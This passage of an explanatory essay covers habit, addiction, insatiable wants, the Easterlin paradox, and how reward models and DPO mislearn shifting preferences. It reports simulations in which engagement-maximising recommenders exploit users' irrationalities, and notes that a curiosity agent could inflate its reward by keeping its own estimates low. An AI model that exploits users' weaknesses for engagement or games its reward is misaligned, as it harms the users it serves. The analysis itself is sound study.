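The three weeks before the bonus began show how far people planned ahead. Someone with foresight would have started cutting down early to make the money easier to earn. Use fell by only 5 minutes a day, and most of that came in the first half of the wait, when a forward-looking person would have had less reason to cut down. In the second half it fell by about 2 minutes, compared with the 16 that the model predicts for a fully forward-looking person. Yet participants correctly forecast that the bonus would affect their use after the payments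 ended, so they knew about the habit but mostly ignored it when choosing. Allcott and colleagues put α at about 0.9, which means people took roughly a tenth of habit formation into account.

The forecasts were accurate, so this isn't quite the bias that Loewenstein and colleagues described. Giving people information may not correct the problem, because these participants already had it.

The optional time limits measured self-control. In the final weeks, 78% of the participants who could set limits were still using ones strict enough to bind. The feature cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which makes little sense unless they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to. Participants with neither treatment also underestimated their future use of the apps, by about 6 minutes a day.

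The best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure comes from a model, not direct observation. The model starts from the 24 minutes a day that the limits saved in the first three weeks, assumes that the limits removed all temptation, and adds the effect of habit. An extra minute a day for three weeks leads to another 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and about 0.49 in total. Those extra minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the long-run effect is 1/(1 − 0.49), or about twice the initial effect.

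If this is right, the limits should have saved more time as people's habits wore off. Instead, the time saved fell slightly, to 19 minutes a day by the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16% reduction is therefore better supported than the 31%, though most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger estimates.

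Other features of the study could have biased the result in either direction. It took place at the start of the pandemic, when people were on their phones more. The surveys walked participants through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that just offering the feature would have had less effect. Participants spent about half of the time the limits saved on other apps on the same phone. It is also uncertain why the effect persisted. Someone who uses Instagram less may crave it less, but they may also have lost touch with people there, which gives them less reason to go back.

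In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people differ. They estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the average loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is small next to the value people get from social media. They also note that short videos have become far more popular since 2020 and that the study included nobody under 18.

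According to the brief, habit formation doesn't have to be harmful, since it can reflect learning or a growing circle of friends. It does damage when combined with poor self-control, because each lapse makes the next one more likely. Time spent on an app increases both with features people enjoy and would happily choose more of, and with features they would have switched off in advance. The experiment varied payments and limits but not the apps themselves, so it can't show how much of the habit came from their design.

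### Wanting without liking

All these models use the same function to describe both what people choose and how well off they are. Suppose that in the earlier example the stock increases only the drive to consume and adds nothing to the pleasure. The consumer would behave exactly as before, settling at 2.5 units. But their true welfare would be c − c²/2 − 0.8S, or −4.625 instead of −0.875, and no one could detect the difference from their purchases.

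There is good evidence that the drive to consume something can grow without the pleasure growing too. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed the *incentive-sensitisation theory* of addiction. They distinguish liking, the pleasure of a reward, from wanting, a sometimes unconscious pull towards the reward that cues can trigger. The theory holds that wanting depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and liking does not. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system respond more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. Wanting therefore grows whether or not liking does, and the sensitisation can last for years.

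*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence. Some of the earliest came from rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats would not voluntarily eat, drink or pursue any other reward. But when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats showed the same facial signs of pleasure as healthy rats, such as licking their lips.

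Increasing dopamine raises wanting. Linnet (2014), in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, describes experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food and, separately, to associate a tone with free food. Researchers then injected amphetamine into a reward area of the brain and tested the rats without food. When the tone played, these rats pressed the lever much more than rats given salt water, but their facial reactions to sugar were no different.

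In another experiment, researchers stimulated part of a rat's brain whenever it encountered a rod that gave it mild electric shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. This is the clearest case of wanting something without getting any pleasure from it, though researchers had to stimulate the brain directly to produce it.

The evidence from people is less direct but points the same way:

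- Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate the taste of sugar and milkshakes as highly as anyone else does.
- Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating.
- In a study of drinkers over ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.
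- Cocaine users in one laboratory repeatedly chose a button that delivered a very low dose over one that delivered salt water, while insisting that both were worthless and that they were pressing them equally.

The main objection is that some brain scans show the opposite of sensitisation. Linnet quotes Robinson and Berridge's earlier admission that recovering cocaine addicts can release less dopamine than other people and have fewer of one type of dopamine receptor. In their later review, they reply that the loss of receptors may result from heavy drug use rather than cause addiction. They add that sensitisation may not show up in a laboratory, where nothing reminds people of drugs. The second reply has some support, since cocaine users show stronger dopamine responses when researchers let them prepare the drug with their usual equipment.

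Another criticism is that many addicts still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge answer that the theory never required liking to fall, only that wanting grow more than liking. They accept part of the blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline.

Rival theories give a larger role to withdrawal or automatic habit. Many addicts do take drugs to escape withdrawal, but withdrawal usually fades within weeks, and people relapse months or years later. Automatic habit might explain why a smoker lights up without noticing, but it less easily explains the behaviour of someone who has to find money, a dealer and a new plan every day. Robinson and Berridge accept that withdrawal, habit and poor impulse control all matter. They also think many people who use drugs never become sensitised. For example, only 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted.

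After thirty years, they conclude that the evidence has strengthened the theory's main claims. They are judging their own work, but many kinds of experiment support the separation of wanting from liking, which is probably the most secure part of the theory. Their claim that sensitisation is the main reason some people become compulsive users is more open to dispute.

The theory was originally about drugs, but Robinson and Berridge now believe that some people become sensitised to gambling, food or sex without any drug. They also report that uncertainty makes a cue more attractive. Rats are drawn more strongly to a cue when food follows it half the time than when food always follows it, which may help to explain the appeal of gambling.

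Linnet's review of gambling disorder found brain responses that fit the theory. Activity was stronger before a possible win in one study and weaker after a win in another. But these studies compared groups of only 12 to 16 people. A weaker response in the brain's reward area is also poor evidence of less pleasure if, as the theory holds, dopamine doesn't produce pleasure.

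## Insatiability: whether wants can ever be met

Fading pleasures and growing habits both suggest that human wants are insatiable, meaning that no finite provision would satisfy them for good. People who say this may be making any of three claims:

- *Non-satiation*: a person always prefers more to less. Economists often assume this.
- *Succession*: once a person satisfies one want, another takes its place.
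- *Impermanence*: satisfaction itself never lasts.

Each claim can be true of someone without the other two. A pensioner who would always take the larger of two free pensions, but who rarely thinks about money and stays pleased with whatever arrives, shows only non-satiation. A keen reader who finishes one novel and wants the next, but stays glad to have read each one and has no use for two at a time, shows only succession. Someone who retires to the coast after years of longing for it shows only impermanence if the delight fades within a year but they want nothing else, including a second cottage.

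Non-satiation is a weaker assumption than it sounds. It concerns choices between options, and it allows each extra unit to be worth less than the last. If x units are worth √x, the first unit adds 1 and the 101st adds only about 0.05. Demand can also grow without non-satiation. In the earlier model of habit, the consumer wants 1 unit at first and 2.5 in the end, but at every stage they would refuse to consume more than they want at that stage.

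### What it would take to keep someone satisfied

In the reference-level model, holding satisfaction at a target, c, means keeping provision, x, that far above the reference level, R, even as R closes a fraction α of the gap each period:

xₜ = Rₜ + c

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ + α(xₜ − Rₜ) = Rₜ + αc

xₜ₊₁ = Rₜ₊₁ + c = xₜ + αc

So provision has to grow by αc every period, without end. If c is 2 and α is 0.5, someone whose reference level starts at 10 needs 12, then 13, then 14, and 62 after fifty periods.

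The requirement is much harder to meet if people judge by proportions. Suppose someone is satisfied only with 20% more than they are used to, and each period what they are used to moves halfway, on a logarithmic scale, toward what they get. Provision then has to grow by 9.5% a period, which multiplies it about 95 times over fifty periods.

The same equations imply that if provision rises by a constant g each period, satisfaction settles at a constant g/α. Flat satisfaction in a growing economy therefore wouldn't prove that the growth was useless, because satisfaction might fall if the growth stopped. If the value of some experiences never fades, as Frederick and Loewenstein allowed, people can keep that part of their satisfaction without growth.

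Lowering the standard works just as well and requires no extra provision. A person who gets 14 and has a standard of 12 has a satisfaction of 2 for as long as neither number changes. The formula gives the same score to a worker whose pay rises every year and to one who has learned to expect little from a bad job. Most of us would judge the two cases differently, and we would also want to know whether the second worker chose to expect less or an employer encouraged it. Anyone who measures success by satisfaction has to judge raising provision and lowering standards separately, especially since lowering standards will often take fewer resources.

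### Leaking jars and natural limits

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about which route to take. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates compares two men who fill jars with wine, honey and milk from scarce sources. One man's jars are sound, so he can relax once they are full, but the other's leak, so he has to keep pouring day and night or suffer extreme distress. Socrates' opponent, Callicles, prefers the leaking jars. He says a man with full jars lives like a stone, feeling neither joy nor pain, and a pleasant life consists of the largest possible inflow. Socrates replies that a large inflow requires large holes. He asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching it all his life, and Callicles accepts that he could.

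In the simple reference-level model, satisfaction is zero when provision equals the reference level, however much the person has. This supports Callicles' claim that people whose wants are met live like stones, feeling neither pleasure nor pain. But the panel surveys suggest that most people settle at a level of satisfaction above neutral, which fits Socrates' picture of contentment better.

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus argued for wanting less. He divided desires into natural and vain ones, held that only some of the natural ones are necessary, and thought that a person free from pain and fear needs nothing more. In *The Principal Doctrines of Epicureanism* he adds that natural wealth is limited and easy to get, while the wealth people seek because of "idle imaginings" has no limit. On this view, only some desires are insatiable, and people can reason their way out of them. Epicurus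 also thought that plain living makes occasional luxury more enjoyable. The reference-level model implies this too, since a single period at 14 gives a satisfaction of 4 to someone used to 10 and 0 to someone used to 14.

Thomas Hobbes, in *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), saw nothing wrong with one desire following another. He defined happiness as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another", and thought that a person without desires could no more live than one without senses. He also argued that people who could be content with moderate power keep seeking more because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. If he was right, making people more secure should reduce what they want, but it would do much less if they wanted more because their pleasures kept fading.

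In 1818, Arthur Schopenhauer combined succession with impermanence and drew a much bleaker conclusion. He argued that wanting is painful because it comes from a lack. In his view, satisfaction ends the pain only briefly before a new want or boredom follows, so life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom. His claims that wanting always hurts and that no satisfaction lasts are weak. People often enjoy looking forward to a meal or a holiday, and the Swedish lottery winners remained more satisfied with their lives many years after winning.

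### Wants that depend on other people

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930) instead distinguishes between *absolute* needs, which we feel whatever other people have, and *relative* needs, which we feel only because satisfying them makes us feel superior. Keynes wrote that relative needs may be insatiable because they rise with the general level. They also can't all be met at once. If five people each compare their income with the group's average, the differences always add up to zero, so they can't all be above it, however rich the group becomes.

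Keynes thought people might soon meet their absolute needs, meaning that they would rather spend further effort on other things. He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He thought the economic problem might then be solved or nearly solved, if there were no major wars and no large rise in population. He suggested a fifteen-hour working week, mainly because people would still want some work to do.

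Keynes was broadly right about economic growth but wrong about working hours. Long hours are weak evidence that people's wants are insatiable and grow as fast as their incomes. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 article on the forecast, points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. Many workers might have chosen a shorter week if their pay had kept up with what they produced.

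### Does production create the wants it satisfies?

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that growing wants were no reason to keep raising production. If demons gave a man a sudden passion for silk shirts or kitchenware every morning, there would be good reason to find him some. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and feeding them made them more demanding, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith thought rich societies were in this position. People want what their neighbours have, so each purchase creates new wants, and companies create more through advertising. In a later edition he put American advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987. He concluded that economists could no longer assume that people are better off when production is higher.

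Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn most of their wants from others, and that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody wrote them, and schools teach children to enjoy literature, yet few people would call literature worthless for that reason.

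Hayek also distinguished influencing a want from determining it. Each company tries to shape what people want, but so do its competitors, and other consumers have more influence than any company. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. That concession matters more when one service selects most of what a person sees or hears, although the person can still leave it.

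Hayek has the better argument about where wants come from. A want can come from a teacher or an advertisement and still be worth satisfying, though whether it is good to create a desire in order to satisfy it is a further question. But Hayek's reply does not answer all of Galbraith's case. Whether production raises people's standards as much as it raises what they have is an empirical question, but if it does, they end up no more satisfied, even if every new want is for something as good as literature.

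### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found a pattern that seemed to support Galbraith. According to *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2022), richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but income growth over the long run does not bring a significant rise in happiness. In the United States, real incomes more than tripled over about seven decades after 1946, while average happiness stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper's main explanation is social comparison. People with high incomes are happier because they compare themselves with people who have less, but when everyone's income rises, the people they compare themselves with get richer too.

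Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008. They argued that Easterlin had failed to find a significant relationship but had not shown that there was none. In Japan, which had been a leading example of growth without happiness, the survey's questions had changed over the years, and life satisfaction rose with income within periods when the wording stayed the same. The American case is also less puzzling than it looks, because the incomes of typical households have grown much more slowly than those of the richest tenth.

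Easterlin replied in *Paradox Lost?* (2016) that critics were confusing short-run changes with long-run trends. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short series that covers only a recovery will show happiness and income rising together. This is a fair objection to short series, but it doesn't answer the point about Japan's survey.

Later results have brought the two sides closer, but they still disagree. Easterlin and O'Connor examined 54 countries over an average of 28 years and found that growth had a positive effect on happiness, but they judged it too small to matter. In Europe, growth predicts long-run happiness once researchers allow for how happy each country was at the start. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) still defends the paradox but acknowledges that it remains controversial after more than fifty years. The evidence therefore favours a small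 effect of national growth on happiness over a large one or none.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether individuals' happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and the three published a joint analysis in 2023. They found that happiness levelled off at around $100,000 only among the least happy fifth of people. For most others it kept rising with income, and among the happiest it rose faster above that point.

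These findings count against the idea of a general income level above which money stops mattering. They don't refute Easterlin, since comparing richer and poorer people can't show whether the richer ones are happier because of what they can buy or because they have more than others. Neither debate tests non-satiation, because someone can prefer a pay rise every time and be no happier after getting it.

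### Adding other people to the reference level

Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, simulated societies in which each person's reference level depends on other people's incomes as well as their own:

next R = α[(1 − w) × own income + w × comparison income] + (1 − α)R

The comparison income is that of someone at a chosen rank among the person's contacts, such as the middle or the top. The weight w sets how much the comparison counts.

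Suppose someone earns 14, compares themselves with someone who earns 20, and has a w of 0.5. Their reference level moves towards 17, so they remain 3 below it even after fully adapting. In general, the lasting gap is w × (own income − comparison income). If both incomes rise by 4, the gap widens or narrows for a while and then returns to −3. This reproduces both halves of the paradox, in which richer people stay happier than poorer ones but general growth has no lasting effect on happiness.

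In the simulations, average well-being rose with income when the researchers turned adaptation off and stayed nearly flat when they turned it on. They conclude that adaptation is necessary for the flat trend and social comparison for the advantage of the rich. But they turned adaptation off by setting α to zero, and α multiplies the social comparison as well as the person's own income, so this turned off both. The result shows that standards have to rise for happiness to stay flat, but not whether they rise because people get used to their own incomes or because they look at other people's.

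The direction of comparison also mattered. When the simulated people compared themselves with richer contacts, average well-being fell over time, even in a growing economy. In another test, half the population suffered a large loss of income. Many never fully recovered, particularly if they gave comparison a lot of weight. People who escaped the loss often became happier because their contacts were now poorer. These results follow from rules the researchers chose, so they show how such effects could arise, not how large they are in real societies.

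### An agent that loses interest in what it has mastered

Samuel Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an artificial agent that moves from one want to the next by design. The agent chooses its own goal. It then receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Let V(s) be the total reward it can expect from state s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ, and let V̂(s) be the agent's own estimate of that total. After each step, the agent can compare what happened with what it expected:

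δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, not a reference level. The result, δ, is the *reward prediction error*, which is positive when things go better than expected. An ordinary learning agent uses these errors to correct its estimates. Gershman's agent also seeks them out, by choosing the goal with the highest expected sum of discounted errors:

U(s) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

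Most of this sum cancels. Writing V̂ₜ for V̂(sₜ), the terms that contain estimates are

(γV̂₁ − V̂₀) + (γ²V̂₂ − γV̂₁) + (γ³V̂₃ − γ²V̂₂) + …

Every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −V̂₀ remains, along with the discounted rewards, whose expected total is V. So

U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s)

This step assumes that the estimates are bounded, which makes the last leftover term shrink to zero. It also assumes that the estimates stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while the agent adds up the errors.

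Suppose γ is 0.9 and a goal is one step away. If the agent can go there and stay, V is 9. An agent that expects a value of only 2 has a U of 7 and pursues the goal. Once it learns the true value, U falls to 0 and it loses interest. For a goal ten steps away, V is about 3.5. If the agent expects nothing from that goal, U is also about 3.5, so the agent tries for it next. A goal it cannot reach has a U of 0. The agent therefore prefers goals that it can reach but has not yet mastered, whereas an agent that maximised V would keep returning to the nearest goal forever.

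Gershman also considers a mixture, kV + (1 − k)U, in which a mastered goal keeps some of its appeal. When k is 0.2, the nearby goal is worth 1.8 once mastered, and the agent leaves for the distant one. When k is 0.5, the mastered goal is worth 4.5, and the agent stays.

Some evidence from people fits the idea. In a gambling task, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people felt from moment to moment. In another experiment, most four- and five-year-olds who had to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but those invited to make a game of it tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. But the children may just have enjoyed jumping. Gershman describes the model as a theory, not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm.

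The formula V − V̂ has the same structure as provision minus a reference level, so lowering expectations helps the agent as much as improving outcomes. Gershman argues that the agent can't cheat by treating every state as rewarding, because its estimates would rise to match, and that slowing its own learning to stay surprised would reduce its reward. The second argument is weaker, since an agent that learned to act well while keeping its estimates low would still get a higher V − V̂.

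Gershman's agent needs goals that it has not yet mastered, but it doesn't need to be provided with more each time, because each new goal gives the same reward of 1 as the last. In an unchanging world with a limited number of goals, it would eventually master every one it could reach, and U would be zero everywhere.

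## What a reward model learns from someone whose wants are changing

Engineers fit a reward model to choices people made in the past, then use it later. By then, people may have tired of something, formed a habit or permanently changed their tastes, so the model can be wrong even when every recorded choice was sincere. These errors arise even if the system only observes people and has no incentive to change them.

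### Snapshot error

Suppose that a listener's reward from song A, minus their reward from song B, depends on how many times they have already heard A:

A's advantage after n plays = −1 + 3 × 0.8ⁿ

The 3 is the appeal of novelty, a fifth of which wears off with each play. The −1 means the listener likes B better once the novelty has gone. B's reward stays the same. The Bradley–Terry formula turns A's advantage over B into the probability that the listener chooses A.

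| Earlier plays of A | A's advantage | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 63% |
| 5 | −0.02 | 50% |
| 10 | −0.68 | 34% |
| 19 | −0.96 | 28% |

The listener starts to prefer B at the fifth repeat of A. A reward model trained on people hearing A for the first time would score it 2 points above B, which is correct for those people. If an app used this score and played A twenty times instead of B, it would predict a gain of 40 points for the listener, who would actually lose about 5.2. Playing A five times and then B fifteen times would have given the listener a gain of 5.1.

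This is *snapshot error*, in which the model treats a preference measured at one stage as the preference at every stage. More first-time comparisons would make the estimate of 2 more precise without correcting the error. The same error can happen in RLHF, where a rater may see a joke or friendly opening line once, while a regular user of the trained assistant sees it every day.

Engineers could fix the model by adding the number of earlier plays as an input, but they would also need comparisons from people who had heard A many times. First-time comparisons contain no information about how fast the novelty wears off.

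### Pooling error

Suppose the app instead gathers equal numbers of comparisons at each of the twenty stages. The listener then picks A 43% of the time overall, and the fitted model gives B a lead of about 0.27 at every stage. This is an improvement, because B is the better choice for a run of twenty plays. But the model is wrong about the first five plays, when the listener prefers A. It also represents a listener who reversed a strong preference as one who had a weak preference throughout and answered inconsistently.

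Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how much real people's answers vary over time. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, in a different order and layout so that people would not recognise them.

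On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, most often when several considerations conflicted. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were. For people whose answers and models were unstable, the error rate in predicting choices was 5–16% higher and grew over time.

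Some of these people seemed to simplify their decisions by considering fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. If someone has thought harder about who should get a kidney, a system should probably give their latest answers the most weight, but if they were tired, those answers may deserve the least. Keswani and colleagues conclude that methods based on choices alone can't reliably show how or why people changed.

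### When more use means less benefit

A model can also mistake rising consumption for rising benefit. In the earlier habit example, a system that measured success by consumption would have recorded an improvement in every period, even as the consumer's utility fell.

The user doesn't even have to change for this to happen. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as its genre and characters, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the corresponding distance for irrationalities, then

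chance of watching to the end = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

benefit to the user = 10 − 100Δ_R²

Doing something else would give the user a benefit of zero. Suppose one video has a Δ_R² of 0.05 and a Δ_p² of 0.8, and another has a Δ_R² of 0.15 and a Δ_p² of 0.1. The user has a 43% chance of finishing the first, which is worth 5 to them, and a 78% chance of finishing the second, which is worth −5.

In the simulation, a recommender that had complete information about its users and chose the videos they were most likely to finish had a completion rate of about 77% and an average benefit to users of −2.4. One that chose the videos users would value most had a completion rate of 46% and an average benefit of about 3. Another recommender started with information only about users' preferences. As it learned their irrationalities from what they watched, users finished more videos but benefited less.

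The size of the loss depends on the formulas, especially on how much the user's other activities are worth. But the basic problem also occurs outside simulations. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment in which some people clicked on links because they were struggling to find the information they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would have made their searches worse.

### Why choices cannot settle the reason

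It might seem that a system could avoid these errors by watching people for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this won't work without further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, p, which turns those wants into behaviour. All the person's biases and lapses belong to the planner. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

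p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to take a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. The theorem applies even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching them for longer can't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, fails too, because the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule. Another is that they want exactly what they do and never make a mistake. A third is that they want the opposite of everything they do and always fail to get it. Each takes little more space to write down than the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of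 someone's wants and biases takes more. Every realistic account also has a mirror image, about equally simple, in which all the wants are reversed and the person pursues the opposite of what they want.

This part of the argument is less formal than the first theorem, because how simple a theory looks depends on the language used to write it. People also seem to work out each other's wants fairly well. The paper attributes this to shared *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about wants or rationality that can't be learned from behaviour alone. For example, we assume that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that this isn't a good thing.

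The habit example shows the same problem without any absurd theories. The consumer ignored the future, so the harm from their stock of past consumption didn't affect what they bought. If each unit of stock had added 0.8 to their utility instead of subtracting it, they would have bought the same amounts and ended up with a utility of 7.125 instead of −0.875. An observer who wrongly assumed that the consumer planned ahead would infer from these purchases that the stock's benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

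So when someone uses an app more each month, at least three explanations fit:

- *Habit*: their tastes are the same, but past use has made the next hour more valuable to them.
- *Changed taste*: they now judge the app by a different standard.
- *Mistake*: the app is worth no more to them than before, but they respond to its cues or ignore the later costs.

All three can predict the next hour of use equally well, but they have different implications for whether the app should encourage it. Reports of enjoyment and choices people make in advance can help distinguish between them. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people gave up money to keep time limits on their phones, which suggests that some of their use was a mistake. But that conclusion assumes that people judge better when they set a limit than when they want to override it. This assumption is reasonable, but it is normative,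 and the data can't prove it.

### How much preferences move

These errors matter only if preferences change enough between training and use. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on this. It surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, crowds and taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they expected to do before the next survey, chose six preferences it might change, and rated those six before and afterwards.

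The main estimate covers 470 experiences that had happened or were under way. After 17.5% of them, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, and those ratings moved by 3.64 points on average. That share depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 70% at one point to 46% at two and 7% at four.

Some of this movement must be noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but few of them can have developed new tastes in three days.

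Noise could even explain all of the 17.5%. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of jumping three points because of mood or carelessness, about the same share of experiences would qualify without any real change. Comparing experiences that happened with those that people cancelled would help settle this, but the estimate excludes the cancelled ones. Almost all the participants were also under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so they are a poor sample of the public, though perhaps a good sample of people who rate answers for a living.

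Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found much more stability over a much longer period. In late 2023, 1,500 people wrote a few sentences describing how they wanted an AI system to behave. About 22 months later, 530 of them reread their statements, and 92% agreed that what they had written still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots every day rose from 5% to 32%, so their preferences had stayed stable despite a great deal of new experience.

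This result also has a weakness, since people who reread their own words may be inclined to agree with them. Asking people to write a new statement before showing them the old one would have been a harder test. When the researchers let participants edit their statements, 47% made small edits. Across all the statements, the only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of people.

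The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they asked about different kinds of preferences. Someone can keep wanting honest, concise answers for years while their taste for spicy food or crowded places changes several times. Li and colleagues also asked about the preferences participants thought most likely to be affected. Their 17.5% is a rate per experience, not per person, so someone with three such experiences would have a 44% chance of at least one large shift if the chances were independent.

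A reward model based on general principles should therefore stay accurate for longer than one based on specific tastes. But principles leave a lot undecided, because two people who both want helpful answers may disagree about which answer is helpful. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what people prefer. Participants in *PRISM-X* talked to four chatbots at a time, and the chatbot they spoke to first or wrote to most was the one they said they preferred in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

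### Do assistants notice the change?

Li and colleagues also tested whether language models keep up with a user's changing preferences. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. At some point a user mentions an event, such as becoming a chief executive, that changes a preference, without stating the new preference. The model must then choose the best of five replies, one of which often suits the old preference.

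All 25 models in the main test did worse when a preference had changed, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they answered wrongly, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were evenly spread. These effects are consistent but small. Most of the errors had other causes, and the models also did badly on preferences that had stayed the same. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.

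A smaller test with newer models shows that part of the difficulty is working out what an event implies about a user's preferences. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58% when they saw only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. People can often infer the change from the event. In a separate check, most annotators picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions.

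However, a language model wrote both the events and their effects on the simulated users, and real people are less predictable. In the human survey, fewer than one-fifth of experiences were followed by a large shift of the kind the researchers counted. An assistant that assumed every major event had changed a person's tastes would usually be wrong, so it may do better to ask the person.

### Giving old choices less weight

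When the records include dates, engineers can reduce pooling error by giving older comparisons less weight. Son and colleagues do this with a version of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a training method that needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the language model has become to give it:

score = τ × log(probability now / probability before training)

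Here τ is a constant. Let h be the score of the answer a person chose minus the score of the one they rejected. Ordinary DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(h) over all comparisons. The new version, *non-stationary DPO*, multiplies each term by a weight:

loss = sum of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log σ(h))

T is the present, t is when the person made the comparison, and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison from the latest time step has a weight of 1, and one from fifty steps earlier has a weight of 0.08. The listener from the earlier example chose song A nine times in ten in January and one time in ten in March. If the two months are fifty steps apart, the weighted estimate is that the listener now picks A 16% of the time. Pooling gives 50%, and the true figure is 10%.

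The method's guarantee assumes that the total change in preferences has a known limit, that every time step supplies a similar amount of data, and that the starting model produces a wide enough range of answers. The proof covers only models whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features. Under these conditions, the expected loss compared with the best model for today's preferences has an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences stay the same.

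Son and colleagues simulated drift in existing datasets, rather than studying people whose preferences changed, and trained a version of Llama 2, an older open language model. In one test, opinions on global issues moved gradually from typical American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other tests, one reward model labelled the older comparisons and a different one labelled the newer ones. Non-stationary DPO's lead reached about 20 percentage points when most labels had flipped shortly before the end of the simulated period. The two methods did equally well when there was no drift. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped ordinary DPO.

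Because the weights depend only on dates, the method can't tell a lasting change of taste from a passing mood, or dislike from temporary boredom. If the listener was only tired of song A in March, they may want it again in May, but by then the January comparisons that recorded how much they liked it will have even less weight.

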